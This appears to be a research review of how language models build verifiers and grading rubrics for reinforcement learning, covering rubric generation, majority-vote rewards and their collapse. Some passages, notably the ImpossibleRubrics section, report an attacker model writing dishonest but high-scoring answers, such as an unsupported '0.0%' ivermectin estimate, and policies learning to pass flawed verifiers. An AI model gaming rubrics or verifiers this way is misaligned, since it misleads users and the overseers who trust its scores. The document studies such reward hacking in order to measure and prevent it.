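If a model's first attempt at a verifier is poor, examples of its errors may help more than further thought. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start with a set of answers that already have labels such as "correct" or "incorrect". A model proposes several small sets of Python functions, each of which checks one property of an answer. The system then improves them in a loop:

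1. It runs the most promising set on the labelled answers and collects wrong answers that passed and correct answers that failed.
2. The model, acting as a critic, looks at some of these errors and diagnoses loopholes, excessive restrictions and missing checks.
3. The model writes up to three revised sets, which join the pool of candidates.

The system chooses which set of functions to revise by scoring how well each set's verdicts match the labels. Sets it has rarely tried get a bonus, and sets with many functions get a penalty. A set also gets a bonus if it accepts more than half of the correct answers and rejects more than half of the wrong ones, which steers the search away from verifiers that reject everything. After 20 rounds, the system returns the best set, which never had more than six functions.

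The table shows F1 scores, which balance the two kinds of error. Each entry gives the score of the first set, the score after refinement, and the refined set's score on answers by a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

| Benchmark | Verifiers by GPT-5.4 | Verifiers by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 38.8 → 80.1 → 74.8 | 46.7 → 62.5 → 77.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 → 79.6 → 78.7 | 38.6 → 64.0 → 58.8 |
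| ComplexFuncBench (tool calls) | 30.1 → 85.1 → 49.7 | 55.6 → 96.4 → 74.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.5 → 42.6 → 37.1 | 29.4 → 81.5 → 79.5 |

Some of the first sets probably gave every answer the same verdict, like the all-or-nothing verifiers in VerifierBench. On AIME, three different models started with exactly the same score, 38.8, as expected if each set did this. Refinement raised scores in nearly every case, by as much as 55 points.

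The gains did not always carry over to another model's answers. GPT-5.4's refined verifiers for tool calls scored 85.1 on the answers used to refine them and 49.7 on the new ones, no better than GPT-5.4's first attempt. The test was still fairly easy, because the questions were the same and only the model answering them had changed. The scores on the original answers are also inflated because they come from the best run after tuning.

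Giving a model the finished verifiers as a tool improved its answers by up to 17 percentage points. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest also using the verifiers as rewards, but they did not train a model with them. Training would be a harder test of the verifiers because it would push the model toward wrong answers that pass all six functions, and the labelled examples might include no such answers.

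The method also needs labels, which the official verifiers supplied for these benchmarks. In a new domain, experts would have to judge a sample of answers, which is usually easier than writing a program that judges all of them. The oracle problem remains, but only for a sample small enough for people to judge.

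## Can models write reliable grading rubrics?

No program can check whether medical advice is sound, so a model building a verifier for such work has to write a rubric for a judge model to apply. Models write useful rubrics when they can work from a trusted answer or from people's preferences, but they often leave out the most important criteria when they see only the question.

### Starting from a reference answer

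Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. The model sees the question and a reference answer. Its instructions ask for 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. It sorts the criteria into four types, to which the researchers gave fixed weights:

| Type | What it covers | Weight |
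|---|---|---|
| Essential | Facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning and completeness | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra detail | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes, which the answer earns credit for avoiding | 0.9 |

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but treatment should start with about 150 because correcting too fast is risky. The model turned this into seven criteria with weights totaling 5.3: two essential, three important, one optional and one pitfall.

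Suppose an answer uses the right formula but recommends giving all 780 at once and never mentions the risk. It fails the criteria for the dose (1.0), the reason for a partial correction (0.7) and the pitfall (0.9). If the judge credits the other four, the reward is 2.7 ÷ 5.3, or 0.51, even though the reference answer warns against this advice.

The researchers also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark out of ten. This worked best overall, although the single mark doesn't show where an answer lost points.

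They used these rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. Compared with training on a judge's marks without a rubric, the best version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini judged both the training and the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the larger gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. The smaller GPQA gain is more trustworthy because those questions have fixed answers.

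Models seem to be worst at writing pitfalls. In a separate test, the trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not its rubrics included pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing a useful pitfall requires anticipating how a model will go wrong, which often takes human expertise. This weakness matters because Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model got worse under rubrics that put little weight on avoiding faults.

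### Without a reference answer

To find out how much the reference answers contributed, the researchers trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, but no rubric | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
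| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's rubrics did at least as well as the physicians' when it wrote them with references. Rubrics written without references led to a worse trained model, but still gave about two-thirds of the improvement over using no rubric.

In a similar comparison, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references reached 34.2%, compared with 32.4% for those by a smaller model, o3-mini. A stronger model can therefore partly make up for a missing reference, probably because it has already learned much of what the reference would contain. That is plausible in medicine, which has a large published literature. It is less likely for a company's internal procedures or a new area of research, where developers may have to pay experts to write reference answers first.

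A reference answer can also be wrong or incomplete. If 150 milliequivalents were the wrong dose, the rubric would make the error an essential criterion. Another reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so the model had to supply most of that rubric itself. Part of the question was about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The model copied the word into the rubric and made explaining their effect an important criterion.

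In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), models writing rubrics for financial research often identified what to check but not the correct value, such as the right figure for a company's debt. This is the oracle problem again. Simpler methods of generating rubrics covered 47–95% of the experts' criteria when expected values were ignored. When the values also had to match, the best of these methods covered only 32.5–46.4%, while a system that drew on expert guidance covered 40.7–80.8%.

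### What models leave out

Comparing the verdicts that rubrics produce is a more direct test than comparing their wording. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people's preferences were known. They favoured pairs that could mislead a judge, for example because the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Human annotators then wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. The table shows how often judges picked the answer that people preferred:

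| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The same judge improved by 22 to 28 points when it used a human-written rubric instead of its own, so the main problem was choosing the criteria, not applying them. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, and newer models may have narrowed it.

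Using more compute to generate up to 32 rubrics per prompt left accuracy roughly flat. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric. In five systems for generating rubrics, between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics.

One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. Another user wanted code to translate every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric rewarded admitting that this was unrealistic, while the model's rubric required a software library the user never mentioned.

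A bad rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics cites an experiment in which rubrics generated by a simple method cut GPT-4o's accuracy on another set of answer pairs from 55.6% to 42.9%.

### Learning to write rubrics from preferences

Instead of relying on a model's idea of a good answer, developers can train it to write rubrics that lead a judge to the right choice. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did this with a system called Rubric-ARM. It consists of two 8-billion-parameter models, a rubric writer and a judge. Both first imitate examples, then take turns learning from pairs of answers labelled with the preferred one:

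1. The writer stays fixed and produces a rubric for each prompt. The judge applies it to both answers and earns a reward for choosing the preferred one, plus a smaller reward for addressing every criterion in the required format.
2. The judge stays fixed. The writer produces new rubrics and earns a reward of 1 whenever the judge, using its rubric, chooses the preferred answer.

Training starts with the judge because an unreliable judge gives the rubric writer a noisy reward. Even with a useless rubric, such a judge would choose correctly about half the time. Training the writer first lowered average accuracy across the paper's benchmarks from 74.8% to 72.4%. An earlier system of the same size, trained only by imitation, scored 70.1%.

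When a test prompt asked whether a thumb war is violent, an earlier judge preferred an answer about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's first criterion required the answer to address thumb wars directly, which led its judge to the right choice. When used as a reward to train a Qwen model, Rubric-ARM raised the model's average score on several benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4. A judge trained to reason without a separate rubric writer raised it to 52.3.

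This kind of training doesn't require hand-written rubrics, but it still depends on human judgement because the preferences determine which rubrics earn a reward. Where a model supplied some of the labels, the rubric-writing model learns that model's preferences too. The reward also depends only on the final choice, so a rubric can earn it with a false or irrelevant criterion that happens to favour the right answer.

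Rubric-ARM's good performance did not carry over to the misleading pairs in *RubricBench*. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 48.6%, or 52.0% with a much larger judge, about the same as guessing. The paper's own system shows a model two answers and asks what makes the preferred one better, instead of asking what a good answer looks like. It pools the resulting criteria, learns a weight for each and selects six for every new prompt. It then finds pairs it still gets wrong and adds criteria for them.

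This system scored 82.8%, almost the same as human rubrics with the same judge (83.1%). However, it learned from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets from which *RubricBench* took its pairs. Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text, but the system may still have learned the preferences of that dataset's labellers. On safety questions it scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for human rubrics.

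A smaller set of preferences may be enough if people also supply general principles. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) left the judge untrained and gave it a written guide to choosing criteria for each pair of answers. Experts drafted the guide, and a search program then kept the edits that made the judge's choices better match about 2,000 human preferences.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

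The savings question could not honestly be answered as asked. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built a benchmark of 169 such tasks. Each supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion that they do not support. Each also has a *certificate*, which lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it must not claim. The test has four steps:

1. A model reads the question and documents, but not the certificate, and writes a rubric worth 100 points.
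2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score the attacker's answer and an honest answer prepared in advance.
4. Another copy of Opus 5, called the *oracle*, checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

The attack succeeds if the answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest one.

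One task asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage with no hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model wrote this rubric, summarised here:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives one percentage, to one decimal place | 15 |
| Does not hedge | 15 |
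| For preventing infection, gives 0.0% because there were no trials | 20 |
| For hospital patients, gives 0.0% or about 50% | 20 |
| Justifies the number consistently, using only the documents | 30 |

The third criterion treats missing evidence as evidence that the drug never works. The attacker answered "0.0%" and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents gave no basis for a probability, scored 36.

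Qin and colleagues tested rubrics by 11 models on 150 tasks, and the attacks succeeded on 8–26% of them. They also used a stress set of 45 tasks, chosen because attacks had already succeeded against at least two of three models' rubrics:

| Source of the rubric | Attacks that succeeded, 150 tasks | Attacks that succeeded, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
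| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 82% |
| One generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | – | 64% |
| The task's certificate | – | 0% |

Rubrics written by seven of the 11 models did worse on the hard tasks than the generic rubric, which was deliberately bad. The attacker may have learned from the detailed criteria exactly which unsupported claims to make. Rubrics based on the certificates were never beaten, so a judge can reward honesty on these tasks if it has the right criteria. But the oracle used the same certificates to decide what counted as a violation, which favours those rubrics.

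The rubric writers were not warned that a question might be unanswerable. Telling them to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced successful attacks on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. The samples were small, and only Sonnet 5's drop was larger than chance would easily explain.

The measured rates also depend heavily on the oracle, the model that checks the certificates. Qin and colleagues changed only the oracle, keeping 45 of Opus 5's rubrics, the attackers' answers and the judge's scores fixed. The success rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the oracle, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8–26% range may be too low because it relies on Opus 5, which flagged the fewest violations, but nobody has established which oracle is right. All three flagged the same 15 answers, but they relied on the same certificates, so any errors in those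 certificates would affect all three.

### Where model-written rubrics are good enough

Model-written rubrics look most dependable when a question has a supported answer and nobody is trying to exploit the rubric. On 48 answerable tasks, rubrics written by three Claude models always ranked the correct answer above both a needless refusal and a confident mistake. But a deliberately bad generic rubric did too, so the test was easy.

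Generated rubrics can also help select among ordinary answers. Qin and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric. On five tasks, none of the answers was honest. On each of the other 13, the answer that scored highest under the generated rubric was honest. Training is riskier than choosing among five answers, because a policy can gradually learn what the attacker worked out by reading the rubric.

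For safety-critical work, and for questions where the right response may be "nobody knows", an expert still needs to supply the limits that models tend to miss. But the experiments with reference answers and preferences suggest that the expert doesn't have to write every rubric by hand.

Rubrics may not suit some kinds of work at all. Chen and colleagues cite a study of legal tasks in which rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true quality ranking, while comparing answers in pairs gave 0.91. Pairwise comparisons also helped in Motwani and colleagues' experiments with stories.

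## Do models improve when trained with verifiers that models built?

Models do improve in the settings researchers have tried, mostly puzzles, mathematics and programming. The gains are most reliable when part of each verdict comes from something other than a model's judgment, such as running code, a proof assistant or a trusted answer. When a model is rewarded only for agreeing with itself, long training on a large set of problems usually helps at first and then makes the model worse.

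### Puzzles with model-written verifiers

He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had one model write puzzles along with programs to check the answers, then trained a smaller model on them. Each of their "environments" is a Python program that generates endless puzzles of one kind, at five levels of difficulty, and checks the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a model from 2024, did most of the work, in five stages:

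1. Claude read sample problems from two reasoning benchmarks and suggested topics. The researchers added some from computer science, such as "shortest paths", and removed topics that fixed rules cannot check. This left about 100 keywords.
2. For each keyword, Claude wrote eight environments. Each has one function that generates puzzles, one that turns a puzzle into a question in English and one that checks an answer.
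3. Claude then reviewed the environments. Each had to check answers without a reference answer, or else set a problem that is easy for a program but hard by hand. Claude also looked for ambiguous questions and shortcuts. It revised the environments that failed, and the pipeline discarded any that failed again.
4. The surviving programs generated puzzles at every level, with no further help from a model.
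5. Claude tried to solve the puzzles. The researchers kept an environment only if Claude's success rate fell significantly as the difficulty rose, which removed puzzles that were trivial or impossible.

Of roughly 800 environments, 418 survived. One of them generates grids like this and asks for the cheapest path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down:

```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
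3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

The path with the lowest total runs down the left side and along the bottom, and adds up to 24. The verifier works out the lowest total for reaching each square in turn, then compares the final total with the model's answer. So it solves the puzzle itself instead of using a check that is easier than solving. This works because a short program can easily do a calculation that is hard for a language model.

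The last stage also removes verifiers that reject everything, because Claude's success rate with such a verifier would be zero at every difficulty level. It can miss a verifier that accepts some wrong answers if Claude still passes less often on harder puzzles.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 of these puzzles. Its score rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on BBH, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, and from 11.2% to 14.3% on BBEH, a much harder version. It also improved at mathematics, from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 9.8% to 14.0% on the 2024 AIME, although the training data contained no real mathematics problems.

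The reasoning gains are less impressive than they look. The trained model's lead on BBH shrank from 9.3 points to 2.8 when the prompt included three worked examples (73.2%, against 70.4% for the untrained model). On BBEH, always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1%. BBH was also one of the benchmarks the keywords came from, so the mathematics scores are better evidence that the skills transfer.

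To find out whether the verifiers mattered, He and colleagues compared three ways of using Claude to reward the smaller model:

| Source of the reward | BBH | BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.9% | 11.2% |
| Match with an answer Claude reasoned out in words | 68.8% | 14.3% |
| Match with an answer from running Claude's code | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| Verifier that Claude wrote | 75.2% | 14.6% |

On BBH, using code instead of written reasoning made a large difference, but using the code as a verifier was barely better than using it to calculate an answer key. On BBEH, the source of the reward hardly mattered. The experiment is therefore good evidence for running code but only weakly supports the paper's claim that writing a verifier is better than writing solutions.

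Variety seems to help too. With the total number of puzzles held at about 16,000, training on 400 environments gave a BBH score of 75.2%, compared with 69.9% for 100 and 71.2% for 25. Automation makes that variety practical. SynLogic, an earlier hand-curated collection, had 35 tasks.

Puzzles are a favourable case because their author can choose rules that a program can easily check. In VerifierBench, models wrote verifiers for tasks that someone else had defined, and they did badly on tasks in business software. In ReSyn, Claude was also much stronger than the model trained with its verifiers, so the paper does not show that a model can improve itself by writing its own verifiers.

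### Models that set their own tasks

In other systems, the model being trained proposes the tasks. According to He and colleagues, the agents in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) invent their own tasks, such as web browsing tasks, and define success with a verifier written in code.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) does this for programming. According to He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, it creates correct reference solutions by running code, so it needs no problems or solutions from people. For example, a model could write a short program, run it on some input, and then practise predicting the output. This avoids the oracle problem because the right answer is whatever the program outputs. But it cannot teach a model whether a program does what a customer wanted, because running the code shows only what the program does.

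A model that sets its own tasks must also be rewarded for setting useful ones. *R-Zero* (2025) rewards the task-setting model when the solver is about 50% confident in its answer, because a solver trained with GRPO learns most from questions it sometimes gets right. However, *R-Zero* checks the solver's answers by majority vote instead of by running code, and rewards based on majority vote have serious problems, covered below.

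*CURE* trains a coder and a tester together. As each improves, it can expose mistakes in the other's work. Without an outside check, though, the two could come to share a mistake, as the programs and tests in the leap-year example did.

Tasks on a real desktop are harder to verify than puzzles or short programs, because the verifier has to inspect files and applications. *UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent, trains an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. Its pipeline generates tasks together with programs that check the machine's final state, and refines those programs.

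A basic test of such a verifier checks that it rejects the untouched starting state and accepts a correct end state. The test catches verifiers that accept or reject everything, but not ones that accept only one way of doing the task.

UI-Mate's 27-billion-parameter model completed 41.0% of a new benchmark of long office tasks, 17.7 percentage points more than the model it started from. It also scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of computer use. These results show that automatically generated tasks can be part of a successful training system for office work. But the model also learned by imitating successful attempts, and people annotated some of the data, so the verifiers' share of the gain is unknown.

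### Verifiers that explain mistakes

A verifier for mathematical reasoning can be more useful if it explains what is wrong, because the model can then revise its answer. It is hard to train a verifier to do this, because if it is rewarded only for correct verdicts, it can invent a reason for rejecting a bad proof and still be rewarded.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a model to grade proofs and uses its verdicts to reward the model that writes the proofs. Another model, the *meta-verifier*, checks the grader's criticisms. The meta-verifier learned from human feedback (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026, *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*), so people still supplied some of the judgement.

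Their own method replaces that feedback with reference solutions. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 and writes "17 × 4 = 78" along the way. It may overlook the mistake when it checks the work alone, but it can easily spot it beside a solution that says "17 × 4 = 68". Self-trained verification uses this difference in three steps:

1. One copy of the model, the student, sees only the problem and the attempted solution, and writes a criticism.
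2. Another copy, the teacher, also sees the reference solution. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's criticism.
3. Training makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's. A second reward encourages correct verdicts.

After training, the student works without reference solutions. Wu and Raghunathan tested it in a loop in which Qwen3-8B wrote a solution, the verifier criticised it, and Qwen revised it, for up to 20 rounds. They used problems that Qwen had solved in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts, and separated out those it had never solved. These are the results for science questions:

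| System | Never solved before | Rarely solved before |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with an untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with the trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The trained verifier also beat an untrained one on hard mathematics problems, by up to a factor of two. The comparison with larger models is less fair, because they received no extra training on this kind of problem and no chance to revise. Some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to solve the problems and passing on hints.

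Simpler training methods did much worse in the mathematics tests. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped slightly, and training it to imitate the teacher's criticisms did not help. Wu and Raghunathan also rewarded the verifier using a meta-verifier's marks, which had little effect. They did not have DeepSeek's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead, so this is weak evidence of how well DeepSeek's own system works.

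The researchers then trained the solution-writing model inside the loop, starting from a version that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. Its accuracy on first attempts, before any criticism, rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest mathematics problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the others. The same amount of further ordinary training produced no improvement.

Most of this improvement did not depend on the trained verifier. The table shows average accuracy on both groups of problems:

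| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with the model criticising itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

About four-fifths of the gain on first attempts comes from the policy's practice at revising its work. In both kinds of loop training, the reward still came from comparing the final answer with a trusted one. The verifier only gave advice, so the policy could not earn a reward by fooling it.

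### Rewards from majority votes

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that new domains may have neither trusted answers nor a reliable verifier. One workaround is to ask the model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 64 answers to each question. Answers that match the most common one earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and GRPO trains the model on 32 of the 64.

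The model trains on the test questions without their answers. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, Qwen3-8B from 26.9% to 46.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 4.6% to 10.0%. Trained models could beat the majority vote of the model they started from, because the votes became more accurate during training. Qwen2.5-Math may have seen the AIME questions before, which casts some doubt on its gain, but the method also helped models from other families.

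These gains are surprising because the votes are often wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one training run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" ten times. It writes 398 three times, the correct 408 once, and six other wrong answers once each, so 398 wins the vote. The three 398s wrongly earn a reward and the 408 wrongly gets none, but the other six answers correctly earn nothing, so six of the ten rewards are right.

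That makes the 92% less reassuring. In the example, the vote accepts three of nine wrong answers and rejects the only right one, so J is 1 − 0.33 − 1, or −0.33. If 408 had won, J would be 1, because a majority vote is a perfect verifier whenever the most common answer is right. When a wrong answer wins, training on the vote reinforces the mistake, and if a right answer is also present, the vote is a worse verifier than accepting answers at random.

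### Why training on votes collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues showed mathematically that training on votes makes a model more certain of whatever it already tends to answer. If p is the share of answers that match the majority, then a round of training carried all the way to its optimum gives:

new share = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, a majority answer's share grows from 40% to 64%, then 83% and 93%, though real updates move only part of the way each time. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is right.

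The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority votes worked as well as reference answers, and sometimes better. Then the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Changing the training settings only delayed the decline, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

Other rewards based on a model's confidence also failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led the model to write very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

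In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced the collapse to the wrong votes. The votes became less accurate before the model's performance dropped sharply, which suggests that the mistakes were leading to more mistakes. When the researchers removed the questions with wrong votes, training stayed stable.

Average accuracy can hide a loss of ability. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which majority-vote training left average accuracy flat or higher, even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Greater consistency on problems the models could already solve made up for the losses.

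Small training sets are much less likely to cause collapse. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, the model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. With 32 problems, it moved about half as far from its starting point as it did with 512. The researchers suggest that with so few problems, the model memorises the answers without changing how it reasons in general. This may explain why majority votes worked in *TTRL*, where the AIME set has only 30 questions.

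In one experiment, almost all of the majority answers to the 32 training problems were wrong, but the model still improved on other mathematics tests. Correct answers cannot explain the improvement. As with random rewards, the training probably strengthened habits the model already had.

A model's explicit judgement of its answers can be a better reward than its confidence. In experiments by He and colleagues, models combined given numbers to reach a target, then judged whether their own expressions were correct. Training on these judgements kept improving accuracy, and an instruction-trained model rose from above 60% to above 80%. The researchers treat this as a way to escape the limits of a model's own beliefs, but the model still supplied the verdicts, and checking an answer took only a little arithmetic. A base model of the same size succeeded with only one of two prompts.

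### Why self-training levels off

Self-training can also run out of improvement without collapsing. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with a pair of equations. A model writes several answers to each question, scores them, drops the low-scoring ones and trains on the one it is most certain of. The equations track two quantities:

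- S, the model's average uncertainty about an answer it writes
- V, its average uncertainty about the answer it selects

Lower is better for both. The gap G = S − V drives the improvement:

change in S = −α × (kG − b)

change in V = −β × (kG − b)

The constants α and β set how fast each quantity improves, and k and b describe how strongly the gap drives learning. The researchers assume that α is larger than β, so the model improves faster at answering than at selecting. The gap therefore shrinks, and improvement slows exponentially.

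The next table uses invented values: α = 0.3, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0.

| Round of training | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (answering) | 10.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| V (selecting) | 6.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Gap | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

More training would bring S down to 4 but no further. If V had started at 5 instead of 6, S would have ended at 2.5. In this model, self-training can achieve more when the verifier starts out better.

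Exponential curves closely fitted ten rounds of real training of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Its accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. But the good fit is weak evidence for the theory, because many processes that level off produce similar curves. The equations also describe how certain a model is, not whether it is correct. A model that converges on a wrong answer becomes more certain too, so the theory cannot predict which models will level off and which will get worse.

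Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected answers with ones from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On one set of problems, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's average final accuracy from 49.2% to 52.5%. On an easier set, where DeepSeek-V3 was only slightly better than the self-trained model, accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The timing of the outside answers (early, late or evenly through training) changed the results by at most 2.2 points, as the theory had predicted.

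### A little outside checking

Outside checks can also prevent a collapse, even if they cover only one answer per question. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model votes as before, but the winning answer earns a reward only if the system can prove in Lean that it is correct.

If the proof attempt fails, the majority answer may still be right, because the system may have mistranslated the question or failed to find a proof. After a failed attempt, the method gives the majority answer a small penalty and favours the more popular of the remaining answers, so that the model still has something to learn from.

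The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and general skills:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Majority vote, with the Lean check | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Reference answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Lean check, but unproved majority answers still earn a reward | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

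The models did about as well when trained with the Lean check as when trained with reference answers. As noted earlier, 84.5% of the answers the Lean check accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% of those a judge model accepted.

The last row casts some doubt on the size of the benefit. If majority answers earn a reward whether or not Lean proves them, the reward is the same as in plain majority voting, so the two rows should match. They differ by up to seven points. Chen and colleagues conclude from the last row that rewarding unproved answers does extra harm, but with identical rewards, either the implementations differed in some other way or results vary a lot between training runs. If results vary that much, the gain of one to three points from the Lean check is uncertain.

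Another option is to buy correct answers for some of the questions. Wang and colleagues found that it matters a great deal which questions those are. They measure the value of a correct answer by how much it would change the advantages in GRPO. Suppose the right answer is 408 and the model's majority answer is 398:

| Four answers | Advantages from the vote | Advantages from the right answer | Distance between them |
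|---|---|---|---|
| 398, 398, 418, 408 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | 3.55 |
| 398, 398, 418, 384 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

In the first row, a correct label stops the model from learning a mistake and teaches it the right answer. In the second row, the label can only stop the mistake, because no attempt was right. Spending a limited budget on questions like the one in the first row gave the largest gains. Choosing questions at random with the same budget did not prevent a collapse.

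Calculating this distance requires knowing the right answer, so the researchers trained two small networks to estimate the distance using the model's answers and internal activity. Their system, CARE, keeps the majority answer where it looks reliable, requests a label where one would help most, and discards the remaining questions. With labels for 20% of the questions, it consistently beat plain majority voting and came much closer to the results of training with every label. In a new domain, labeling even 20% could take a lot of expert work, since a set of 17,000 problems would need 3,400 trusted answers.

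Even a poor outside check can help if it only adjusts how much each vote counts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers and gives more weight to those it confirms, which can stop a popular wrong answer from winning. Only 25–39% of the answers the tool accepted were correct, according to Gupta and Joshi, but the method beat plain voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse, presumably because it removed too many correct ones.
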